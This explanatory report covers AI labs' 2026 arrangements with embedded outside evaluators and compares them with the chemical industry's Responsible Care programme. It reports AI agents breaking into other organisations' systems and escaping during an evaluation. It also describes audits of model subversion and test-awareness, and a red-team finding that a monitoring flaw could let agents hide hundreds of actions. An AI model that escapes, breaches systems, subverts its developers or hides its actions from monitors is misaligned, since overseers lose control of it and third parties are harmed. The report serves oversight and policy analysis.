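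The accord extended a form of outside evaluation to companies that had promised little. xAI had never signed the 2023 commitments, and in September it had offered only Musk's approval. Google and Meta had already used outside testers for their models, and they now also promised outside assessment of their safety controls.

For OpenAI, the accord may have had the opposite effect. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four evaluators and said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the announcement did not mention Altman's promise of 12 September. He thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the accord but fall short of employee-level access, and that OpenAI appears to be retreating from the stronger commitment. Mother Jones reports that many AI researchers made the same complaint about access. Mowshowitz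 also calls the evaluators credible and hopes this first phase will lead to more.

ITPro reports that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but in the sentence ITPro quotes, OpenAI says only that the work helps to fulfil the accord. By citing the accord, OpenAI can be judged against it, and a company can meet that standard without showing that its evaluators have the same access as employees.

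Anthropic went ahead with its own, stronger pledge after signing the accord. On 15 October, two weeks after the signing, it announced that six METR employees had started work in its offices with access roughly like that of its own staff, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The accord spread a weaker promise to the labs that had made none, and gave OpenAI a lower standard to cite. In the two-lab example, the weaker promise wins if buyers can't tell it from the stronger one, and a customer who reads that all six companies have agreed to independent evaluation would have trouble telling them apart.

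### Why OpenAI answered so quickly

Customers are an unlikely reason for the speed of Altman's reply, which came on the day of the essay, before any business could have moved its contracts to Anthropic. He might have expected to lose customers if he said nothing, but he gave no sign of it, and Anthropic's sales growth had been slowing that summer despite OpenAI's troubles. Amodei puts more weight on recruitment. He writes in his November essay that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says that once a few have done so, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says there is only "sometimes" a similar effect with customers or the media.

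The evidence for **staff pressure** is stronger. The 1,200 people who signed the July letter included employees of both labs, and Coxon had worked at both. Altman said that pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in the weeks before the essay, so the company was probably already partly receptive to Amodei's proposal. In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz described the labs' employees at an October conference as "freaking out", but impressions gathered a month later can't show why Altman acted in September.

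Amodei's account of recruitment also comes from an interested party. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say a safety practice attracted them, expecting Anthropic to like the answer. A rival that believes them would overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, but would still have a reason to copy it. Recruitment could therefore spread pledges even if few candidates cared about them.

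Two facts suggest that staff pressure can't be the whole explanation. Google's employees also signed the July letter, but Google did not match Anthropic's pledge. And in October OpenAI fired three employees. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the three had violated its rules on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

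By September, a growing number of US lawmakers wanted new rules, and a company that had just let in evaluators could argue that it didn't need to be forced. The threat of regulation probably explains the accord better than it explains Altman's reply. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, presented the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation while protecting the public. The president, who had rejected Amodei's call for rules, signed the accord.

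A more cynical argument is that the leading labs would welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them and benefit from it. Embedded evaluators fit this theory reasonably well, because they cost Anthropic and OpenAI a small share of revenue and would cost a startup a much larger one. But the theory also implies that Google and Meta, which are richer still, would rush to join, and they didn't.

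Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them a motive to promise openness. Alberto lists "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the readings of Amodei's essay. OpenAI would not have wanted investors to ask why it had not let in evaluators when its main competitor had, especially so soon after the Hugging Face attack. But slowing down is awkward to promise investors, since every new capability helps justify a higher share price, and an evaluator might publish something alarming just before the sale. No public statement or document shows that the offerings influenced either company's decision, though they help explain why both could promise openness in September and then bargain over trade secrets in October.

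**Shared alarm** is the explanation the labs themselves would give. It fits the pattern of replies, since the two companies that promised the most were the two whose agents had been in the news for breaking into other people's systems. But a wish to repair a damaged reputation would produce the same pattern. Alarm also doesn't explain why Musk and Hassabis, who said they agreed with Amodei, promised so little.

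The best-supported explanation for OpenAI's quick reply is that a scandal and worried employees had already prepared the company to accept a pledge like Anthropic's. The other motives may also have contributed, and only OpenAI's internal records could show how much each mattered. A lab without a recent scandal might well have replied as Google did.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

No Chinese company signed the accord, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba took part in the exchange between Amodei and his rivals. China's state media reacted with hostility. The Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wanted the United States to keep its export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate on safety.

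A columnist in The New Indian Express draws on a paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four outcomes, called "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it with chip controls. But in the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, and having fewer chips doesn't change that belief. Amodei writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

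Likewise, a Chinese lab trying to catch up has little reason to give outside evaluators the access an employee has, and even less if they are American. Participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast recorded in the week after the essay, described the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as still "turning the crank".

Access before release matters more at developers that publish their models for anyone to download than at Anthropic, which can switch a model off. Outsiders can test a downloadable model only once it is out, and the developer can't take it back if they find something dangerous. An embedded evaluator who saw the model during training could give a warning while there was still time to act.

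## What each lab had put in place by December 2026

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that had promised to embed evaluators, had both signed agreements with outside organisations, including METR. Either company could therefore truthfully say that the best-known evaluator in the field was examining it. Anthropic had given METR roughly the access that Amodei promised. OpenAI had agreed to let METR study a single training run and was still negotiating a review of its monitoring system.

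### The conditions that evaluators asked for

Six days after Amodei's essay, evaluators and academics set out what they thought a credible arrangement needed. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September, and Reuters later put the number above 200. They asked every frontier lab to embed evaluators on at least these terms:

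- **Independence.** The lab doesn't own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant commercial business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
- **Several evaluators.** The lab brings in more than one organisation, with expertise in different dangers, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
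- **Openness.** Evaluators can describe their methods, findings and access, and can speak directly to the lab's board. The lab has a limited time to request cuts, and only to protect critical trade secrets, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
- **Protection from retaliation.** An evaluator that reaches an unflattering conclusion doesn't have to fear a lawsuit or the loss of its funding.
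- **Access.** Evaluators see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments would see, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can talk to relevant staff one to one.

The openness condition allows more redaction than Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" suggests. A lab can redact a trade secret and still meet the condition, but it fails if it removes a conclusion to avoid embarrassment or takes months to decide what to remove.

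Staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce signed the letter as individuals. They have an interest in generous access and secure funding, but they also know what the work requires. Transluce's chief executive and chief scientist both signed, and two months later Transluce accepted terms from OpenAI that fall well short of what the letter asks for. Even if evaluators agree on a standard, a lab can still offer less, and an evaluator that refuses may get no access.

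### Faculty and its parent company's business with Anthropic

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, Faculty, did not meet the letter's condition on commercial ties. Its parent company, Accenture, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture benefits when companies adopt Claude, so it might lose work if Faculty's report on Anthropic were harsh.

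Anthropic had practical reasons to start with a consulting firm. Accenture can supply far more staff than METR and has enough other clients to survive losing Anthropic. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". But when Anthropic announced the partnership, it said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report, which people would need to know to judge whether to trust the reports.

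### The bargaining over who controls reports

Both labs were still negotiating those terms in early October and were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic said that seeking significant control didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, which leaves open that it described some of them.

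Anthropic had also kept the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. If it counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as new, it can veto Faculty's reports.

Reuters also saw a contract of the kind labs already use, which bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies ask this of most firms they work with, and it does little harm when the firm repairs the office network. But almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is confidential, so the clause could let the lab block nearly every sentence of the report.

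Because they worried about leaks, the labs also considered barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. If this had applied to whole organisations, METR could have examined Anthropic or OpenAI but not both, and the public would have lost its best source of comparisons. METR later signed with both, so the labs either dropped the idea or kept it only for individual staff. The protocols for assessors that OpenAI published with its agreements have a section on "cool off periods", which presumably limit how soon someone can move from one lab to a competitor.

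Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the letter, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. A written right to publish doesn't remove the pressure on evaluators, because the lab still decides whether to invite them back.

### METR inside Anthropic

The six METR employees who moved into Anthropic's offices in October got roughly the access that Amodei had described. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology news site, reports that Anthropic's staff may share almost all information with them, but not users' data, legal information or the architecture of its models.

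The letter's signatories accepted an exception for customers' data, and architecture is the sort of trade secret they were willing to let labs protect. But if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to read, METR might notice the effect on its tests and, without access to the architecture, be unable to find the cause.

The letter doesn't include the legal exception. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, and the company's lawyers presumably had views on what it had to disclose and to whom. METR can find out what the agents did, but perhaps not how the company decided what to tell people.

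METR will publish an analysis covering matters such as the level of risk, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information that falls into narrow categories defined in advance. If METR found that Anthropic's monitoring had missed some of its agents' actions for three weeks because of a new network design, Anthropic could ask METR to remove the description of the design, but not the fact that the lapse happened or how long it lasted. Under a general right of approval, Anthropic could have asked METR to remove all of this, and METR would have had to argue for each sentence.

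Punto Informatico calls even this a form of editorial control, which is true in a loose sense because someone other than METR can change the text. The arrangement is much closer to what Amodei promised than to the control Reuters' sources described. It also leaves METR free to examine whatever it thinks matters, including whether Anthropic follows its own policies.

METR's terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is in contact with other evaluators, including Accenture, Faculty, SecureBio and Hugging Face, and will sort them into three tiers based on how much they can see and whether they need its permission to publish. Tiers are a sensible way to give an unfamiliar firm limited access at first, and they help meet the letter's request for several evaluators. But because Anthropic can withhold a higher tier, a firm that hopes to move up has a reason to avoid displeasing it.

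Punto Informatico reports that evaluators are supposed to be independent of the developer, for example by not holding its shares or taking its funding. METR meets that standard, but Accenture doesn't because Anthropic pays it directly.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying they would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Each assessor agreed its own scope with OpenAI before starting, and that scope determines its access. Mowshowitz gives the fullest account of what each one received.

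Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months on whether its models could covertly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion. It will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Demanding tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
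- If a model did plan subversion, its reasoning would give it away.

The claims are well chosen because they compensate for each other's weaknesses. A model that recognises tests could pass the second while behaving badly in real use, but checking the third would reveal this if the records are complete. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models, including unreleased ones, along with training data, records of changes made during training, behaviour that its monitors flagged, and researchers who can explain it all.

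Apollo will publish two reports and list in them the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

The rule for conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learned from one unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. Without access to the logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. There is a decent argument for the rule, since one engineer may be mistaken and publishing a rumour would be unfair. But it lets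 OpenAI decide whether to confirm the facts that an outsider would find hardest to prove. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also refuse Apollo information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property.

METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success, is where models tend to pick up habits such as cheating. METR can sample saved versions of the model from different points in the run, the records of its attempts, and whatever the monitors caught. It chooses its own priorities within those limits. A further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring system depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

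In October METR had proposed a much broader survey of misbehaviour and asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its scope was "less expansive". METR also wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack escaped during an evaluation, so even a thorough study of one training run might miss a similar incident.

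Transluce has six weeks to examine the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves with users. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Testing such models was a large part of the case for embedded evaluation, because outsiders can already test released models. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release models.

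Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a lab that recently considered buying its assessor has a closer relationship with it than the letter's signatories had in mind.

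### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but these terms fall well short of that. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, listed the gaps. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

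That last rule affects the employees an evaluator would most want to meet. Someone worried about a skipped test would have to accept that the company will know about the conversation before it begins. An approved list is probably a good way to learn how a system operates, but a poor way to find out when it fails.

Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He considers this check the main job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo's claim about internal use comes closest because it concerns what happened inside the company, but it is about how models behaved. A lab could pass all four assessments while ignoring its own rules on when to release a model.

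Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called the METR project extremely narrow, but thought the four collaborations were reasonable and a worthwhile first step towards better ones. Mowshowitz agrees and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do this.

In its announcement, OpenAI says it has given assessors "deep access" but doesn't claim that this is employee-level access. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote that they would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can ask the company for a statement about things they hear informally.

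Starting small is reasonable for something new, especially when a leak could give a competitor the results of an expensive training run, but that defence is weaker because Altman had not promised to start small. Anthropic also had no standards to follow and faced the same risk of leaks, yet it gave METR much wider access a month earlier.

### The three dismissed researchers

The sharpest criticism came from the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October. OpenAI's official reason was that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but two of them blamed their contact with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three were safety researchers who had worked closely with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. All three regard the November terms as a retreat that makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

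One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the attack. He wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and he called Altman's promise an overpromise that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

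Balesni's account of the negotiations fits what Reuters' sources described, and OpenAI's published terms support Korbak's point about access, though people who have just lost their jobs aren't neutral witnesses. There is much less evidence about the dismissals themselves. The three may well have broken a rule, but that rule may also have forbidden sharing information that an embedded evaluator needs. Nothing public shows what they shared or with whom.

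Mowshowitz points out that, whichever account is right, OpenAI dismissed people over sharing information in a collaboration with outsiders and then invited more outsiders in. An employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list would need a lot of courage to start a conversation.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American labs had not promised employee-level access. Reuters' October report on the negotiations and Boise State Public Radio's November report on OpenAI's assessors describe embedded evaluators only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Other labs may also have had them, because a company can sign such an agreement without announcing it, and reporters were following the two labs that had made the promise.

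Some of these companies had already let outsiders examine more than their finished products. METR lists Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the partners in its pilot risk assessments, and xAI among the companies that have given it free use of their models. Google and Meta also took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which METR could read the raw reasoning of their internal models. Each company then received a private report and decided which of its confidential information METR could publish.

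METR intends to repeat that exercise periodically. Like embedded evaluation, the exercise covers the whole company, but the company chooses what to hand over, and METR staff aren't in the building, where they might come across something else. Its advantage over Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements is that it covers several labs in the same way.

Apollo Research also tested Meta's Muse Spark and listed the result in May 2026. The test covered sabotage and whether the model recognized that it was being tested, among other things. It covered only that model, not Meta's own practices.

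### The arrangements side by side

| Lab and evaluator | Staff and length | Access | Right to publish | Gap from the September promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Faculty (Accenture) | Not reported | Training, staff and release decisions; details still open in September | Terms still open in September; Anthropic can approve reports by new firms | Other business with Anthropic; possible veto on reports |
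| Anthropic: METR | Six people; end date not reported | Like the risk-assessment team's, without user data, legal information or architecture | METR publishes; Anthropic can request cuts in defined categories | Small, mainly the withheld information |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring; approved staff | Two reports; staff conversations need confirmation | Short, with a set scope and no Slack |
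| OpenAI: METR | Not reported | Records and saved models from one training run | After OpenAI redacts confidential information | One run instead of the company |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks; perhaps eight more in 2027 | Selected models, alignment tests and approved researchers | Nothing public about internal-only models | Short, and silent on the models outsiders can't test |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not reported | "Deep access", not defined | Some findings; mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers | Closer to a supplier than an inspector |
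| Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | No embedded evaluator named in the Reuters and NPR reports | – | – | Never promised employee-level access |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the only one in the table that roughly matches what Amodei and Altman described in September. Its arrangement with Faculty provides the wide access they described but lacks the independence. OpenAI's assessors, apart perhaps from Goodfire, look more independent than Faculty but have far less access.

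### What the evaluators had published

The four November agreements were too recent to have produced much. If Apollo began in mid-November, its four months will end in mid-March 2027. The published findings come from earlier, more limited arrangements and give some idea of how the new ones may work.

METR and Redwood tried to defeat OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August and published their summary on 22 October. Each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied both on site and lent them devices that never left the building. One of the weaknesses they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

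OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what it had redacted, so readers can't tell whether the summary includes the most serious weakness. Apollo's November terms are better on this point because Apollo can explain how cuts affect its conclusions. This change is the best evidence for OpenAI's claim that its arrangements will improve with time.

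Reuters reports that during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on their third and last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted some non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

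METR and Redwood also said that they had decided what to write and what to cut partly out of worry that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. That was a defensible judgement, because a lab that never lets anyone in again is worse for the public than a gently worded report. It also means that evaluators may soften a report without the lab requiring it, and a contract that gives them full editorial control can't prevent that. The letter's signatories asked for protection from retaliation by the lab that an evaluator had examined, whereas METR and Redwood were worried about labs that hadn't yet invited them.

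METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September, could speed up AI research. It said it had not assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour follows the goals and limits its developers intended. Tom's Guide reports that METR did the work unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary while METR approved the final text. That was before the six METR employees moved into Anthropic, and under their terms Anthropic no longer has a general right to edit. In late October Mowshowitz wrote that METR had questioned the method of an Anthropic Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. This finding would probably reassure a customer, although a low estimate is worth less when the evaluator doubts the method behind it.

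### Whether a buyer could tell a strong arrangement from a weak one

A purchasing manager comparing Claude with ChatGPT in December 2026 would learn from both companies that independent organisations, including METR, were working inside them. Both companies would answer yes on a supplier questionnaire about whether independent evaluators have access to their internal models. OpenAI also lists four assessors to Anthropic's two, which sounds better. This is close to the two-lab example in which a rival makes a less demanding pledge that looks the same, except that OpenAI's pledge isn't trivial and its assessors may find things that matter.

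The manager could do better with four questions:

1. Can the evaluator examine whatever it thinks relevant, or only an agreed project?
2. Can it speak privately to any employee?
3. Who can cut its report, for what reasons, and can the evaluator say that cuts were made?
4. What other business does it do with the lab?

Answering these questions for OpenAI takes an hour or two because OpenAI and its assessors published many of their terms. That openness let critics identify the weaknesses within a day. Anthropic's arrangement with METR also does well on the first and third questions. For Faculty, the fourth question has a discouraging answer, and the first three had none when Anthropic announced the partnership. A lab that publishes a limited agreement in detail can therefore get worse headlines than one that announces a partnership and leaves the terms for later. This is the opposite of what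 Grossman's argument about silent sellers implies.

Few buyers will spend an hour comparing these arrangements, and nobody yet grades them on buyers' behalf. The letter's conditions would make a workable standard, and its signatories wanted such terms standardised and enforced. For now, researchers, journalists and officials are best able to tell the arrangements apart. They buy very little from the labs, though they can embarrass a lab and may influence the engineers it wants to hire.

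Even a buyer who understood the difference might not pay for it. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI reported that its agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when they ran with the setup it uses for ChatGPT. Anthropic says the behaviour it found in its own models is unlikely in ordinary use. Both companies are describing their own products, but if they are right, much of what embedded evaluators look for happens inside the labs and matters little to a customer who only wants a reliable assistant.

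A customer that gives an agent access to its own systems has more reason to care about outside evaluation, because the agent's behaviour then depends on some of the training and monitoring that the evaluators examine. It would learn most from seeing an evaluator publish something the lab would rather have kept quiet, and from seeing how the lab responded. A bank signing a one-year contract in December would have to choose before Apollo had finished its work at OpenAI.

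## Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme

By December 2026 embedded evaluators had worked inside the labs for a few months at most, too short a time to show whether they make a lab safer. The American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, has a much longer record. It began in 1988 and required no outside inspections until the 2000s, so researchers can compare the programme with and without inspections. Larger American factories have also had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987, whether or not their owners belong to the programme.

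### A promise to rescue a shared reputation

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the chemical industry was already getting worse, and the share of people with a favourable view fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the best-known study of the programme, King and Lenox explain that a careful company therefore suffered for a careless one's accidents and could do little about it alone. They call the shared reputation a "reputational commons" because any company can damage it and all of them depend on it.

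Canada's chemical trade association devised Responsible Care. Its American counterpart, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted the programme in 1988 and made it a condition of membership, according to Debra Phillips, who later managed it. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe. One critic, drawing on the association's confidential documents, argued that the programme was a publicity effort to hold off regulation.

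Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and using less office paper could count. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust rules also limited how far competitors could punish each other.

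Voluntary programmes like this one spread easily. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it, and that other industries, such as electricity and paper, had based their own programmes on it.

### Members polluted more and improved no faster

Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the government's emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 to study 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each factory's pollution with that of others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

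Larger and better-known companies, which had reputations to protect, were more likely to join, but so were companies that polluted more than their peers. The heavier polluters had the most to learn from other members, and after an accident they could point to the programme as evidence that they had taken care. Economists call this tendency of worse performers to join adverse selection, and *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

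Members then reduced their pollution, measured relative to similar factories, more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, about 6 percent of a standard deviation a year, and it stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. That test is weak because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox were more confident in concluding that membership hadn't made companies improve faster.

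King and Lenox also checked whether the programme had helped the whole industry, whose toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. They suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. Members seem to have benefited without making the effort, whereas in the usual account of free riding, outsiders benefit from the good reputation that members earn.

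King and Lenox's method can't fully separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. Members may have found it harder to cut pollution from the start, or may have reported their emissions more honestly. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were measuring. For example, pressure from regulators on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly change what Dow's plant in Louisiana emits. If membership works, pollution from the Louisiana plant should fall after Dow joins.

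A study published in 2013, covering 1988 to 2001, found that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent, at a time when the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year. An earlier draft of the study had found no change in most of its calculations and an increase of 7 to 9 percent in some. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but none of these results suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

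Members didn't reliably keep their promise of openness either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, describe how the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 with nine questions about their policies, which members were supposed to make public. About 19 answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information. By then the association had introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these were voluntary and didn't check whether companies were obeying the law.

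### Accidents fell even without outside checks

The two researchers who found that members polluted more also found that members had fewer serious accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. A different method, which paired members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

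Companies had much more self-interested reason to follow the safety codes than the one on pollution, because an explosion wrecks their own plant and injures their own staff, while much of the harm from emissions falls on people who live nearby. Li and colleagues make a similar point about safety, and add that the benefit didn't last. Between 1995 and 2010 members had no significant advantage over other companies, perhaps because the others had caught up.

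### Outside certification and the companies that objected

In 2002 the association decided to require certification by outside auditors. Phillips gives several reasons. Progress had levelled off in some areas, and few people outside the industry recognised or supported the programme, which led to calls for independent oversight. Regulation had also come to cover more of what the programme required. The share of requirements that went beyond regulation fell from 87 percent in 1988 to 25 percent by 2002. King and Lenox's findings may have contributed too. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited their research with a direct role in improving the programme.

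Members argued intensely over certification. Some worried about the cost during a downturn, or thought that paperwork would replace ethics. Others said nobody had shown that certifying management systems improved performance.

The majority went ahead. Accredited auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its facilities, and confirm that it had a system for managing environmental, health, safety and security risks. Companies could choose between two versions, one built on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They also had to report performance data, which the association published on its website. Companies had until the end of 2007 to obtain their first certificates and had to renew them every three years.

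The association had about 180 members when King and Lenox wrote, and Phillips put the figure at more than 120 in 2006. Certification may have driven some companies out, but mergers and the downturn could also explain the drop. The remaining members still had about 90 percent of the country's chemical production capacity, so the largest producers mostly stayed.

SOCMA, a trade association for makers of speciality chemicals, left Responsible Care in September 2005. It had licensed the programme for 15 years and required its members to take part, a requirement it cited in testimony to the Senate that July. The 18-month review that preceded its departure must already have been under way when it testified.

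SOCMA's president, Joseph Acker, called Responsible Care a "one-size-fits-all approach" designed for large manufacturers, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* (2006). About half of SOCMA's roughly 280 members had sales of less than $25 million, and 40 percent of these small companies had no environmental, health and safety manager. SOCMA's replacement programme, ChemStewards, let each company choose one of three difficulty levels. Most companies had until the end of 2008 to have an outside verifier visit, Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* reported in 2005.

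ChemStewards was easier for small companies, but it kept outside checks and still has them, according to SOCMA's *ChemStewards White Paper* (2026). The dispute seems to have been mainly about how much a small company should have to do. A buyer who saw that a supplier's programme included "third-party verification" would still have had to find out which programme, and at which level.

### What certification changed

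Two studies compared Responsible Care members with other chemical companies before and after third-party certification became mandatory in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no detectable effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results make a large improvement unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

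The most likely reason is that auditors certified how companies managed their risks, and a factory can have excellent procedures for meeting a low target. Most of the programme's requirements had also become law by then, so companies outside it had to do many of the same things. Every member also needed a certificate, so having one didn't distinguish careful members from careless ones.

Certification has looked more effective elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which facilities certified under ISO 14001 improved their environmental performance. But companies choose whether to seek certification, so those that do may already have been keener to improve. If so, certification could help identify better companies without causing the improvement.

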